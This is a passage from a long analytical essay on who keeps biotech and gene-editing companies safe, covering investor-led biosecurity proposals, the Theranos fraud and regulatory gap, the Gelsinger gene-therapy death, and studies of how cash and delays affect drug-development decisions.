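Some investors want to change the rules on these grounds. Joe Lonsdale, of the venture firm 8VC, argues in *What America Needs from a New FDA Commissioner*, published after Marty Makary left that post in 2026, that the US demands 12 to 18 months of laboratory and animal work that Australia has shown to be unnecessary. He wants leading hospitals or other outside reviewers to approve first trials instead of the FDA. Lonsdale does not compare injuries in Australian and American trials, which is the evidence his proposal most needs. The proposal would also remove one of the two safeguards that defenders of the present system rely on, at the stage when least is known about a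 treatment.

A rough calculation shows when the argument about delay is strong. Suppose that an extra year of animal studies holds up a treatment, that one such treatment in ten eventually works, and that a working one saves 200 lives a year. The delay then leads to 20 deaths on average. Suppose also that the extra studies again have an 8% chance of exposing a toxic treatment. Even if a toxic treatment would kill all 30 patients in a first trial, the studies would prevent only 2.4 deaths on average (0.08 × 30), far fewer than the delay would cause.

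For a rare disease, where a working treatment might save ten lives a year, the delay leads to one death on average, and the studies may well be worth it. Many gene-editing trials are for rare diseases. The calculation also omits the company's duty to volunteers, who accept the danger on the understanding that somebody has done the checks.

Investors do not all want a weaker FDA. Modina, Ruggles and Makower (2024), in *Regulatory Pathway for Cell and Gene Therapies in the United States*, surveyed investors and developers, only 26 of whom met their criteria. Nearly three-quarters said approval took longer than they had planned. Half blamed FDA staff turnover, and half blamed a lack of transparency. Seven of the 12 investors who answered the question said such problems would lead them to invest less. These are mostly complaints about a disorganised regulator, although 38% of respondents also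 objected to the FDA changing its requirements during a review.

When the Trump administration laid off FDA staff in 2025, dozens of biotech executives and investors asked the Senate's health committee to help restore the agency's core functions, BioPharma Dive reported. Peter Kolchinsky, who runs the specialist fund RA Capital, created No Patient Left Behind, the group behind the letter, according to BioSpace's *Biotech Leaders Implore Sen. Cassidy To Step Up*. The group's *A Letter to FDA Commissioner Marty Makary* (2025) reported that 82% of the executives and regulatory specialists the group had surveyed were worried about the FDA's ability to function. Shares in several gene-therapy and vaccine companies fell 5% to 10% after Peter Marks, head of the FDA centre that reviews gene therapies, resigned, according to BioSpace's *Marks Sudden Departure From FDA Magnifies Uncertainty, Sends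 Biopharma Shares Down*.

Investors evidently value a competent regulator, perhaps because buyers and doctors trust the products it approves, but they do not always welcome a strict one. Roy (2026) reports a survey by a coalition of patient groups, companies and investors in which 84% of biotech investors had reduced, paused or ended investments in rare diseases because of uncertainty at the FDA. The coalition complained that the same FDA centre had become less flexible. In 2025 the centre turned down about half of the late-stage rare-disease programmes it reviewed, compared with one in 20 over the previous two years. If investors leave when reviewers reject more programmes, stricter regulation can weaken the oversight that expert investors provide.

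### Safety terms that investors could set

In ImpactAlpha's *With oversight lagging, biotech VCs must lead on safety*, Aparupa Sengupta and Helia Samani argue that venture funds should examine a startup's biosafety (protection against accidents) and biosecurity (protection against deliberate misuse) as well as its science. Both work for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit that also works on biological threats. They cite a laboratory in Reedley, California, where a company stored pathogens without permits. The case led to federal charges.

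Sengupta and Samani also appeal to investors' self-interest. They point to *Caremark*, a Delaware case holding that directors can breach their duties if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for catching legal violations. They warn that a fund without a record of its safety checks may find it harder to insure its directors. *Caremark* applies to directors, so it affects a fund mainly through the partner who sits on the company's board. The company's shareholders, rather than an injured patient, would bring the claim.

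There are several concrete proposals:

- In 2019 NTI suggested that investors make biosecurity a condition of funding and devote about 1% of each investment to it. It estimated the cost at $2,500 to $25,000 for a young company and $500,000 or more for a growing one.
- Funders who join the compact described in NTI's *International Bio Funders Compact* promise to review biosafety and biosecurity before paying, to check compliance afterwards and to put a named person or team in charge.
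- NTI's *Risky Business* describes a checklist for such reviews. A funder first spends a few minutes finding out whether a project involves dangerous pathogens. If it does, the funder asks whether the laboratory can do the work safely, whether it has reduced the risks, whether the benefits are large and whether a safer method exists.
- Companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers and the sequences they request. An investor could require a startup to buy only from suppliers that do this.

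The 1% figure is generous. NTI counted 38 early-stage deals in synthetic biology in 2017, worth about $480 million, so 1% would have averaged roughly $126,000 per company, at least five times NTI's estimate of the cost. Even so, venture firms have shown little interest. The compact began in June 2024 with three signatories, the vaccine funder CEPI, the Global Health Security Fund and Sentinel Bio. NTI still lists only those three, and none is a commercial venture firm. NTI also says that private funders often have few or no biosecurity safeguards, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that investors keep companies careful.

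The measures would do little for patients in gene-editing trials. NTI's *Bio Funders Compact* (2024) gives the example of reviewing research that could produce highly transmissible and virulent agents. A company editing liver cells would pass the quick screen without being asked about off-target edits. A more useful term for such a company would resemble Booth's advice for drug development generally, which is to agree before an experiment on the results that would stop the project. A fund could make such a limit, on liver results for example, a condition of its next payment. Venture contracts are private, so outsiders cannot tell how many include such a condition.

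NTI describes no test of whether its reviews prevent accidents. DNA screening has a longer history but a similar gap. Five suppliers founded an industry consortium in 2009, three years after a *Guardian* reporter ordered a piece of smallpox DNA to a London flat, and by 2022 it had 23 members. According to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), new members must show that they can screen orders, but the consortium does not require them to show it again. GEN's *Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* calls for a legal requirement to screen, which suggests that its signatories do not think voluntary commitments are enough.

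### Where trouble should appear

If defenders of the system are right, companies overseen by both regulators and specialist investors should be careful. Trouble should appear where no regulator checks the product, as with embryo editing, or where specialist investors stay away. Theranos, which specialist health investors declined to fund, is the obvious example of the second.

The evidence against this view would be skipped studies or hidden results at companies that both the FDA and specialist investors were watching. Injuries alone would not refute it, because an honest company can run every sensible test and still harm a patient. Good behaviour is also hard to interpret, because specialists may fund companies that were already careful and reject those that were already careless.

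This view differs most clearly from the critics' on what happens when a company runs short of cash. If the FDA and specialist funds are both doing their jobs, a shortage should not affect safety testing, because neither the reviewer nor the next investor will accept less of it.

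## Theranos and the case against founder control

Some critics think the greatest danger is a founder whom nobody can overrule. Such a founder chooses the directors and may remove any who ask awkward questions. California Healthline's *While Theranos' Board Can Give Advice* summarises a *New York Times* report that founder control is common in Silicon Valley and leaves boards with little say, even over who runs the company.

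These critics also worry about companies that outsiders cannot examine. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, have good reason to look for bad news about a listed company. Betting against a private company is very hard, and its investors usually cannot sell quickly if they start to have doubts.

A controlling founder also has more to lose than anyone else if the company fails, which ought to encourage care. Critics cite Theranos, a Californian blood-testing company whose founder, Elizabeth Holmes, never sold a share, as proof that a large stake may not make a founder careful.

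### What the machine could do

Holmes founded Theranos in 2003, after leaving Stanford in her second year. She wanted to test a few drops of blood from a fingertip instead of drawing it from the arm, using a machine the size of a desktop computer instead of a hospital laboratory. The machine that Theranos used on patients, the Edison, could run only immunoassays, which use antibodies to detect a substance in the blood. According to McGinn (2022), in *Startup Ethics*, Holmes insisted that its successor, the miniLab, also handle general chemistry, blood-cell tests and tests that copy DNA. Theranos never used the miniLab to test a patient.

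In 2010 Theranos signed a contract with Walgreens, a pharmacy chain, to offer blood tests in its stores. By the summer of 2013 Holmes knew the miniLab would not be ready for the September launch. She and Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, the company's president and at the time her romantic partner, told engineers to alter other manufacturers' machines to take fingertip samples. According to a complaint against Holmes by the SEC (2018), the US agency that polices the sale of shares, Theranos ran at most 12 tests on its own machine and 50 to 60 on altered ones. It ran the remaining hundred or more on ordinary laboratory equipment or sent the blood to other laboratories.

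*USA v. Holmes* (Nguyen, 2025), the opinion that upheld the criminal convictions, describes demonstrations in which visitors gave blood in a room with a Theranos machine. The machine ran a "null protocol", which tested nothing, while employees secretly ran some of the samples on other companies' equipment.

The SEC alleged these differences between what Holmes and Balwani told investors and the facts:

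| Subject | What investors heard | The facts |
|---|---|---|
| Range of tests | The company's machine could handle over 1,000 billing codes for tests | It ran 12 tests for patients |
| Equipment | Theranos made all its own analysers | Most tests ran on other manufacturers' machines |
| Military use | The armed forces used the machine in Afghanistan and on medical helicopters | They never did; three defence contracts brought in about $300,000 |
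| Drug companies | Their logos appeared on favourable reports | Theranos employees wrote two of the three reports |
| Walgreens | 800 or 900 stores would offer the tests by the end of 2015 | The expansion had stalled |
| Revenue in 2014 | More than $100 million | Little more than $100,000 |

### A company short of cash

Critics of venture capital can also cite Theranos, because it was nearly out of money when it began testing patients. In November 2013 Balwani told Holmes that the company had $15 million left. It was spending up to $2 million a week, so the money could have run out in less than two months. Surekha Gangakhedkar, who managed the development of the tests, had urged Holmes to postpone the Walgreens launch because the latest Edison was still unreliable. Gangakhedkar resigned, and later testified that Holmes had replied that she had promised customers a date and did not have much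 choice.

A shortage of cash may explain why the deception at Theranos grew so large in 2013, but it does not explain why nobody stopped it afterwards. The company raised more than $700 million between late 2013 and 2015, yet it kept using the Edison for patients and dismissing employees' complaints. By then, correcting the record would have meant telling the new investors that Holmes had misled them.

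### Votes and directors

Holmes protected her control before Theranos's largest fundraising. *Columnist Reveals Letter* (Keown, 2015) describes a 2013 letter asking shareholders to approve a new class of shares with 100 votes each, for Holmes alone. The SEC alleged that shareholders had only a few days to decide. MedCity News reported that one shareholder denied signing the consent form, although the company had reportedly called the approval unanimous.

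Afterwards Holmes owned just over half the shares but had more than 99% of the votes, because each of her shares carried 100 votes. She could have sold almost all of them and kept control, since holding one share in every 100 would have given her 100 votes against 99 for everyone else.

But Holmes already owned over half the company, so she could probably have outvoted the other shareholders without the special shares. The new shares protected that power from dilution in later funding rounds. Investors can still press a founder with extra votes to resign, as they did with Uber's founder, Travis Kalanick, in 2017, but the founder has to agree to go.

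An earlier episode suggests that legal control was only part of the problem. John Carreyrou, the *Wall Street Journal* reporter who exposed the company, writes in *Bad Blood* that the directors decided in 2008 to replace Holmes as chief executive after learning that she had exaggerated revenue forecasts. She talked them out of it in one meeting, so they never found out whether she, as the largest shareholder, could have replaced them. Boards can lose such contests even when the founder has no shareholder votes, as OpenAI's did after dismissing Sam Altman in 2023.

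By 2015 the board had 12 members, including Holmes. According to Fortune (2015), she had chosen them for their government connections, not their understanding of the technology. They included two former secretaries of state, Henry Kissinger and George Shultz, and only two physicians (Kokalitcheva, 2015). In an investor's lawsuit, Shultz and another director, the retired admiral Gary Roughead, testified that they had not felt qualified to question the technology, evidence that the law firm Knobbe cites in discussing directors' duties. They also said they had not known, even after newspapers began to report it, that the company's equipment could not run all the tests Holmes advertised.

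Theranos employees who understood the machine's faults told Holmes about them, but had no power over her. The directors had only a little, and they did not understand what the machine was doing. A few pathologists on the board would certainly have asked better questions, but that might not have saved the company.

### Who invested

Many of the largest investors were rich families, including the Waltons, who founded Walmart, and the family of Betsy DeVos, later US education secretary. Rupert Murdoch also invested. Investors in the last two rounds confirmed in writing that they could afford to lose their entire investment.

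Some investors with medical expertise chose not to invest in Theranos. Carreyrou describes Holmes leaving a meeting at MedVenture Associates, a firm that backed medical technology, after she failed to answer the partners' technical questions. Bill Maris, who then ran Google's venture fund, GV, said the fund had looked at Theranos more than once and declined. A member of its life-science team had gone to a Walgreens for a blood test and left with doubts.

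Knowledge of health care did not always protect investors from being taken in. Partner Fund Management, a San Francisco investment firm with funds dedicated to health care, invested $96.1 million in February 2014 after two months of due diligence, according to Fortune (2016). One of its managers, Brian Grossman, testified that Holmes and Balwani had told him Theranos had received $200 million in revenue from the Department of Defense. The firm later sued Theranos.

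### What employees tried

McGinn's study follows ten Theranos scientists and engineers who behaved responsibly. Eight took their concerns to a manager, usually Holmes or Balwani, and eight resigned. Four gave evidence to outsiders, and three testified at Holmes's trial. McGinn records no case in which management made the change an employee had asked for. The study cannot show how many employees noticed the same problems and kept quiet, because McGinn chose only people who had behaved responsibly and drew much of the material from Carreyrou's book.

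The problems began long before the pharmacy launch. Ana Arriola, the chief design architect, urged Holmes to pause a study in which terminally ill cancer patients were to use an early device at home. Holmes refused, saying that drug companies wanted the system. She suggested that Arriola consider whether Theranos was the right place for her, and Arriola left.

Erika Cheung joined the laboratory straight from university in October 2013. Before testing one patient's vitamin D, she ran a control sample with a known level of the vitamin through an Edison. The machine failed twice. A colleague from the research department deleted two data points as outliers, tested the patient's blood and sent out the result. Cheung testified that this happened often and that nobody had defined an outlier. She later refused to run a hepatitis C test on an Edison and used a commercial kit instead. When she raised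 the quality failures with Balwani, he told her to decide whether she wanted to work there. She resigned in April 2014.

Tyler Shultz found that the Edison detected 65% of positive syphilis samples on one run and 80% on the next, while the company's validation report gave a figure of 95%. He also objected to how Theranos handled proficiency testing, in which an outside agency sends laboratories samples whose contents only the agency knows. Theranos tested some of these samples on both the Edison and commercial machines but reported only the commercial results, though it was using the Edison for patients. Shultz, using a false name, described this to a New York state official, who called it "a form of PT cheating". When he wrote to Holmes again, Balwani severely reprimanded him, and Shultz resigned.

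Tyler Shultz told his grandfather, the director George Shultz, what he had seen, but his grandfather sided with Holmes. If his own grandson could not convince him, a stranger had little chance of doing so.

Theranos threatened to sue both Shultz and Cheung. Shultz's parents paid heavy legal bills to help him. In June 2015 the company accused Cheung of breaking the non-disclosure agreement she had signed on leaving, because she had talked to Carreyrou. She wrote to the federal laboratory regulator that September, 17 months after she resigned, and inspectors arrived within weeks. Theranos sold tests in Walgreens stores throughout those 17 months.

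### The inspection and the trials

Inspectors from the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the federal agency that oversees clinical laboratories, concluded that Theranos's practices put patients in "immediate jeopardy". They found quality-control failures in tests on both its Edison machine and altered commercial machines. Theranos then voided every patient result from the Edison, tens of thousands in all. The trial judge later found that this decision was not voluntary. Kingshuk Das, who directed the laboratory after the inspection, testified that the Edison was "unsuitable for clinical use", Courthouse News reported.

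In July 2016 CMS barred Theranos from running a clinical laboratory, and the company dissolved in September 2018. Holmes kept control until March 2018, when she gave up her 100-vote shares in a settlement described in the SEC's *Theranos, CEO Holmes, and Former President Balwani Charged With Massive Fraud* (2018). She also paid $500,000 and accepted a ten-year ban from running a listed company, without admitting or denying the allegations. By then, other shareholders would have had to get back more than $750 million from a sale before she received anything. A founder in that position gains nothing from a modest success, which creates the incentive to gamble that Broughman and Wansley describe.

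In January 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of four counts of fraud and conspiracy against investors. It acquitted her on the four counts concerning patients and could not agree on three counts involving investors who had bought shares in 2013. Six months later another jury convicted Balwani on all twelve counts, including those concerning patients.

Holmes was acquitted of defrauding patients, but that does not mean the tests were safe. To prove fraud, prosecutors had to show a scheme to deceive patients for money. One patient testified that Theranos had told her she had HIV, when two later tests showed she did not. Another received wrong results about her pregnancy. Nguyen notes evidence tying Balwani to sending inaccurate results and buying advertisements in Arizona.

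Compensation was also lopsided. The court ordered Holmes and Balwani to pay $452 million to 12 investors. The 75,217 Walgreens customers in Arizona who had paid for Theranos tests got back $4.65 million in fees, about $62 each.

Holmes began an 11¼-year sentence in May 2023. The appeals court upheld her conviction in February 2025 and then refused to rehear the case (ABC7 News, *Court denies ex-Theranos CEO Elizabeth Holmes' petition*). In March 2026 the trial judge, Edward Davila, cut the sentence to 10¼ years under a newer rule for first offenders who have not caused "substantial financial hardship". His order, much of which appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Theranos Fraudster Elizabeth Holmes' Sentence Reduced by 1 Year* (2026), relies partly on investors' assurances that they could afford to lose their entire investment. Prosecutors objected that Holmes still intended to work in health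 technology and was advising her partner's diagnostics startup, but Davila thought her notoriety would make it difficult for her to commit a similar fraud.

Holmes is due to move to a halfway house in Texas in August 2027, according to The News International's *Theranos founder Elizabeth Holmes approved for halfway house move next year* (2026). She has asked President Trump to commute her sentence, and the Justice Department listed the request as pending in January 2026, according to ABC News' *Elizabeth Holmes asks Trump administration to commute her prison sentence* (2026). The Supreme Court has declined to hear Balwani's appeal.

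### The gap in the rules

Theranos tested patients for about two years before regulators stepped in, because it used a gap between two agencies. The FDA reviews test kits and machines that companies sell to laboratories. CMS certifies the laboratories and checks their staff, equipment and quality control. A laboratory-developed test is designed, made and used within a single laboratory. The FDA had long claimed the authority to regulate these tests, but from the 1970s it mostly chose not to. Many were simple tests that hospitals made for their own patients. CMS inspected the laboratories, but no agency reviewed the tests before patients relied on them.

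The original plan to put a Theranos machine in each Walgreens store did not fit the exception for laboratory-developed tests, and in 2011 Walgreens executives warned that Theranos might need FDA approval. The two companies rewrote their contract the next year. Until approval came, couriers would carry the blood from the stores to Theranos's central laboratories, and Theranos could describe everything it did there as laboratory-developed. Holmes told investors that she was seeking FDA approval voluntarily because it was the "gold standard".

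The FDA disagreed. In meetings and letters from late 2013 through 2014, its officials told Holmes that they did not consider the company's tests laboratory-developed and that Theranos needed clearance. Holmes agreed to submit the technology for review, but Theranos kept testing patients in the meantime. The gap was therefore partly one of enforcement, since the FDA had decided that its exception did not cover Theranos but did not stop the company.

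In 2024 the FDA issued a rule to end the exception in stages over four years. Laboratories objected that the cost of review would force them to drop useful tests, especially for rare conditions, and their trade associations sued. In March 2025 Sean Jordan, a federal judge in Texas, struck the rule down before its first stage took effect. He held that a laboratory's test is a professional service, not a medical device, so Congress had never given the FDA power over it. The government did not appeal, and that September the agency restored the old wording of its regulations.

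The ruling left the FDA weaker than it was in 2013, when it could still claim the power even if it declined to use it. A similar company today would still face CMS inspections, fraud law and FDA control over equipment it sold to others. But if it altered bought machines in its own laboratory, as Theranos did, it would have a better argument for avoiding FDA review than Holmes had.

### Science that nobody could check

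Outsiders might have caught the problem earlier if Theranos had published its results. In February 2015, John Ioannidis, a Stanford researcher known for studying unreliable science, complained in the medical journal *JAMA* about this "stealth research", noting that information about the company came from newspapers and magazines and almost none from scientific journals. Carreyrou's first article appeared eight months later.

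Theranos used press coverage in place of evidence. Holmes gave interviews to the *Wall Street Journal*, *Wired* and *Fortune*, and put the articles in the binders she sent to investors. Investors who read them would have seen several respected publications agreeing with the company, but all of those publications had relied on Holmes for their information.

In 2019 Ioannidis, Ioana Cristea and Eli Cahan looked at health startups worth more than $1 billion to see whether Theranos was unusual. Most had published little scientific research, and few of their papers were highly cited. They concluded that a high valuation does not indicate a solid scientific record. But a count of papers cannot show whether a product is safe. Some of these companies sold services that involve little new science, and a drug developer may publish few papers while giving the FDA thousands of pages of data.

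### How much applies to gene editing

Gene-editing founders rarely have the voting control Holmes had. In the invented company described earlier, the founders, staff and university together held 28% after the Series B round. Dilution alone would not end their control, because if those shares had ten votes each, they would carry about 80% of the votes. Founders rarely get such shares because they have a weak bargaining position over so many funding rounds. CRISPR Therapeutics, Intellia and Editas, another early CRISPR company, all listed with one vote per share. Their scientific founders were mostly professors, and hired executives ran the companies. If something goes wrong at such a company, the board can replace the chief executive, but the investors on the board may also prefer a risky plan.

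Gene-editing companies also tend to have different boards from Theranos's. Specialist funds usually fill their seats with partners trained in science or medicine, and independent directors often come from drug companies. Such directors would not say, as Shultz and Roughead did, that they felt unqualified to question the technology, but they still see mainly what managers show them. Their expertise doesn't help if nobody tells them about a worrying liver test, or if the company never looks for large deletions.

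Defenders of the present system cite the investors as their best evidence. They argue that specialists did their job with Theranos, because people who knew diagnostics asked technical questions, got poor answers and did not invest. Pfizer, the drug company, also supports their case. It studied the technology, found Theranos's answers evasive and had no meaningful dealings with the company after 2008. Even Partner Fund Management's investment does not defeat the argument, since Holmes lied to the fund's managers and no investor can check everything.

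But the experts protected only themselves. Pfizer did not warn other companies, and Holmes put its logo on a report that Theranos had written. Maris explained GV's refusal in public only after the *Wall Street Journal* had published its story. Investors who decline have no duty to explain why, and doing so could expose them to a lawsuit. Holmes raised the money from people who asked fewer questions. The reply therefore holds for gene editing only to the extent that other money is hard to find. A company in the middle of expensive trials might struggle without specialist investors, but a single billionaire could fund an early-stage company.

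The biggest difference between Theranos and gene-editing companies is regulation. Theranos kept testing patients while the FDA insisted that it needed clearance, but the same objection would have stopped a gene-editing trial. Hospital doctors also run gene-editing trials and see the patients' blood results themselves, whereas doctors who questioned a Theranos result had to ask the company's own laboratory. The laboratory's director, Adam Rosendorff, testified that he had felt pressure to defend the results. He quit after refusing to defend them again.

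The FDA depends on the company for much of its information. Theranos passed proficiency tests by choosing which machine's results to report. A dishonest gene-editing company could do something similar by running several searches for off-target edits and submitting only the most favorable result. The penalties for being caught are severe, and a reviewer may ask for the raw data, but neither helps unless somebody notices the selective reporting.

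Gene-editing companies publish more than Theranos did. Their basic tools came from universities, so rival laboratories can test them and report their faults. Scientists learned about large deletions at the cut site this way. Intellia and Vertex both published early results from their patients in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. But outsiders have a harder time examining a company's guide RNA, delivery particles and manufacturing process, and a private company may not publish its animal studies until after it has treated patients.

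## Whether money and deadlines change safety decisions

Theranos was weeks from running out of money when it began testing patients, but one fraud cannot show how money affects people who intend to be honest. In genetic medicine, critics usually cite the death of Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer in a gene-therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania, in 1999. The scientist responsible for the trial owned part of a company that stood to gain if the trial succeeded.

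### The Pennsylvania trial

Gelsinger had a partial deficiency of ornithine transcarbamylase (OTC), a liver enzyme that helps the body get rid of ammonia. Babies who lack the enzyme completely usually die. Gelsinger controlled his milder form with medicines and a low-protein diet, although excess ammonia had put him in a coma in December 1998. The trial's doctors infused a disabled adenovirus carrying a working copy of the gene into the artery that feeds the liver. This kind of gene therapy adds a gene without editing the patient's own DNA, but it can provoke immune reactions, as gene editing can.

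Steinbrook's *The Gelsinger Case* describes a phase 1 trial in which each small group received a higher dose of the virus than the last. The investigators first planned to treat dying newborns but switched to adults with mild disease, partly because an adult can give informed consent more freely than the parents of a dying baby. As a result, the people who took the risk had little to gain. Some members of the federal committee that reviewed gene-transfer trials objected to this, but the committee approved the plan 12 to 1, with four abstentions.

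On 13 September 1999 Gelsinger became the second person to receive the highest dose. Earlier participants had suffered fevers, aches and temporary rises in liver enzymes. Within about 18 hours Gelsinger was jaundiced and confused. He died on 17 September of a severe immune reaction to the virus.

FDA inspectors then reviewed the records of the university's Institute for Human Gene Therapy, and in January 2000 the agency stopped all the institute's trials. That November it accused the director, James Wilson, of six kinds of violation. Wilson was the trial's sponsor, so he was answerable to the FDA for how it was run. He later gave his own account in *Lessons learned from the gene therapy trial for ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency* (Wilson, 2009).

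| What regulators and investigators alleged | Wilson's account in 2009 |
|---|---|
| Earlier participants had liver reactions severe enough to halt the trial under its own rules, and the researchers did not tell the FDA promptly | The reactions were temporary, but some of the government's allegations "had merit" |
| The researchers did not promptly report new monkey experiments in which high doses of similar viruses killed animals | The team thought the results added nothing new and planned to put them in the next annual report |
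| Gelsinger's ammonia was too high for him to qualify | The level moved above and below the limit, and the doctors thought this did not matter, but the written rules gave them no such discretion |
| The researchers changed the trial plan without telling the FDA | The team recorded up to 54 changes in some revisions but failed to report them all |
| The consent form left out the monkey deaths and played down side effects in other participants | The team could have done better |

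The consent form is the most troubling item. The law professor Robin Fretwell Wilson (2010), in *The Death of Jesse Gelsinger*, found that the form Gelsinger received omitted the monkey deaths, which had been disclosed in the version the university's ethics board approved in 1995. The board had told the researchers not to change the form without permission, but relied on them to comply.

The monkeys that died had received earlier versions of the virus at a dose 17 times higher than Gelsinger's. Monkeys given the same dose of the version used in the trial survived, but had bleeding under the skin. James Wilson believed he had a wide margin of safety. He now thinks any result that could conceivably be relevant to a trial should be reported immediately to the regulators, the ethics board and the volunteers.

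### Wilson's shares

Wilson helped found Genovo in 1992, before he moved to the University of Pennsylvania. The company held rights to market his discoveries, and by 1999 it was paying his institute more than $4 million a year. Wilson and his immediate family owned 30% of the company, and the university owned 3.2%.

The university's conflict-of-interest committee had already reviewed this arrangement in 1995, and asked how Wilson could make unbiased decisions about research in which he had a financial interest. Steinbrook found that a draft of the minutes also included a question about how Wilson and the university could avoid liability if a patient died, and that the final version omitted it. The committee let Wilson keep his shares on condition that they carried no votes and that he stayed off the company's scientific advisory board. He also gave up his share of royalties from Genovo's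 products. The consent form for volunteers stated in one sentence that Wilson, Genovo and the university had a financial interest in success, but gave no amounts.

According to Robin Fretwell Wilson, the university's internal papers implied that the stake was worth $28.5 million to $33 million when the university approved the deal. In August 2000, 11 months after Gelsinger's death, a Seattle company agreed to buy Genovo for shares that would have given James Wilson about $13.5 million and the university $1.4 million. The buyer's share price then fell steeply, and James Wilson says he made much less.

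The Gelsinger family sued in September 2000 and settled within weeks. Federal prosecutors settled their own case, which alleged false statements to the FDA, the NIH and ethics boards, in February 2005. *U.S. Settles Case of Gene Therapy Study That Ended With Teen's Death* (2005), a Justice Department release reprinted in the University of Pennsylvania Almanac, gives the terms. The university paid $517,496, and the Children's National Medical Center in Washington, where one of the investigators worked, paid $514,622. Wilson could not sponsor an FDA-regulated trial for five years. His two main colleagues, Mark Batshaw and Steven Raper, accepted three years of supervision. Nobody admitted wrongdoing. In *A comment from Paul Gelsinger on gene therapy and informed consent*, Gelsinger writes that the family did not support the federal settlement and had only wanted an apology for his son's death.

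### What the money can be shown to have caused

Wilson at first called the accusation of a conflict of interest unfounded. He argued that the disease was too rare to interest companies and that Genovo neither sponsored the trial nor directly paid for it. Steinbrook, however, lists Genovo and the NIH as major funders of the research and of Wilson's laboratory. Both statements may be accurate, because a company that pays a large part of an institute's budget supports its trials even if none of the money is earmarked for them.

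The trial had commercial value even though OTC deficiency is rare, because a virus that safely carried a gene to the liver could have treated many other diseases. Two *Washington Post* reporters found that Genovo had attracted tens of millions of dollars from companies interested in delivering genes to the liver and lungs, and that Wilson had called OTC deficiency a perfect test. In 2009 Wilson accepted that success could have raised the value of his shares. He concluded that the influence of money is "very difficult to rule out", including in his own trial.

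The 2005 settlement required Wilson to write an article about the lessons of the case, so readers have some reason to doubt the remorse he expresses in it. But none of the published terms required him to concede the point about money.

That concession does not show that the shares changed a decision. No published document shows anyone weighing Genovo's value against a safety report, and the trial moved slowly, taking almost two and a half years to treat 18 people. Late reporting was also not confined to scientists with shares in a company. After Gelsinger's death, the NIH and FDA reminded researchers of their duty to report side effects, and the NIH soon received nearly 700 reports from gene-transfer trials, some of them about earlier deaths. If many of those researchers had no financial stake, poor reporting was normal in the field, but the count does not separate researchers with a stake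 from those without one.

Wilson also blames a lack of money for oversight. Each research nurse handled as many as three trials at once. A quality team of at most seven people checked manufacturing, animal work and patient care for up to seven trials. Individual grants and contracts did not pay for enough staff, and Wilson says he should not have gone ahead without more. A university laboratory with no deadline from investors therefore skimped on safety in much the way critics expect startups to.

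A trial in the Gelsinger case might have established more. *Legal liabilities in research* identifies one question the judge would have faced, which is when an undisclosed conflict of interest makes researchers liable. But the case was settled before trial, and no public court record exists, according to Robin Fretwell Wilson's chapter *Estate of Gelsinger v. Trustees of University of Pennsylvania* (2009). In a later article, she observes that a conflict of interest does not prove that a researcher's judgement was affected, and that such proof will probably never appear unless the researcher confesses.

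The case is also a poor test of venture capital, because Genovo's known backers included Biogen, an established biotechnology company, and Wilson's shares gave him no control. It does support fuller disclosure of scientists' interests and a rule against holding shares in a company while running a trial of its treatment. The university adopted such a rule in 2003, with exceptions for compelling circumstances. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Looking back, years after Penn gene-therapy death* (2009) reported that Wilson was concentrating on the test-tube and animal studies that he said scientists should have done a decade earlier.

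### Cancer drugs at small companies

Data on many companies can reveal patterns that a single death cannot. *Organizational Scope and Investment* (Guedj and Scharfstein, 2004) used research summaries published between 1990 and 2002 to follow 235 cancer drugs that publicly traded companies had put into phase 1 trials. It compared large drug makers with small companies, which had annual revenue of $30 million or less and usually no products on the market.

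The small companies moved 61% of their drugs into phase 2 within two years, against 45% for the large ones. Those drugs then performed worse, shrinking tumours in about 6% of phase 2 patients, against 12% for the large companies' drugs. Guedj and Scharfstein blame the managers' incentives. The head of a company with only one drug may lose the company by abandoning the drug, whereas a large drug maker can move its staff to a better project. Adjusting for the drugs' originality and market size made almost no difference, which suggests that the small companies' results don't come from gambling on more original drugs or bigger markets.

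Guedj and Scharfstein then divided the small companies by whether they had more or less than $30 million in cash:

| Type of company | Drugs entering phase 1 | Moved to phase 2 within two years | Of those, moved to phase 3 within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 139 | 63 (45%) | 22 (35%) |
| Small, less cash | 55 | 28 (51%) | 7 (25%) |
| Small, more cash | 41 | 31 (76%) | 1 (3%) |

The small companies with the most cash advanced the most drugs and got the worst results. This is nearly the opposite of the claim that running short of cash makes companies reckless. Companies with little cash had to persuade outsiders to pay for phase 2, and outsiders are less attached to a weak drug than the company's managers are. The finding supports defenders of staged financing, who see each funding round as a chance to stop.

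About 62% of the small companies' drugs had a partner, usually a larger drug company that helped pay for development in return for rights to sell the product. Those drugs advanced at about the same rate as the others, so expert partners with money at stake did not screen out the poor ones, which counts against part of the defence.

The study measures whether drugs worked, not whether they hurt people. Three months on a useless drug is a real loss for a cancer patient, but it is different from a company hiding a toxic result. Guedj and Scharfstein also left out 65 drugs from private companies, which are the companies most likely to depend on venture capital. They thought venture funding might help, because investors release money gradually, or do harm, because investors might want a phase 2 trial under way before the company lists on the stock market.

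For gene editing, the study is best read as a warning about well-funded companies with one product. Many rare-disease trials merge phases 1 and 2, so the study's main measure, the step from one phase to the next, hardly applies to them. A merged trial has no natural point at which the company must decide whether the first results justify continuing.

### What happens after a delay

A missed deadline can make a company less willing to stop a project. Guenzel and Liu (2024), in *Excess Commitment in R&D*, compared companies' expected and actual finish dates for trial phases in more than 10,000 projects that US companies began between 1985 and 2019. The average phase ran almost a year late.

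Companies abandoned 31% of projects after a typical phase. Projects with delays one standard deviation longer were about 4 percentage points less likely to be abandoned. Delayed drugs might have been better ones worth waiting for, so Guenzel and Liu also looked at delays caused by hospitals being crowded with other companies' trials. These delays had a similar effect.

The pattern was stronger when the chief executive's wealth depended heavily on the share price, and twice as strong when the same person had been in charge throughout the phase. A shortage of cash did not explain it. This supports the critics' broader suspicion that personal stakes affect scientific decisions. An executive may fear that dropping a late project will look like admitting failure.

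The evidence of harm is much weaker. Drugs that reached the market because of this reluctance to stop had slightly more reports of side effects, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Side-effect reports on approved drugs also don't show what happened to volunteers in trials. The finding suggests that directors of a gene-editing company have reason to be wary when a late trial produces an ambiguous result and the executive who started it is arguing to continue.

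### Debt, injuries and recalls

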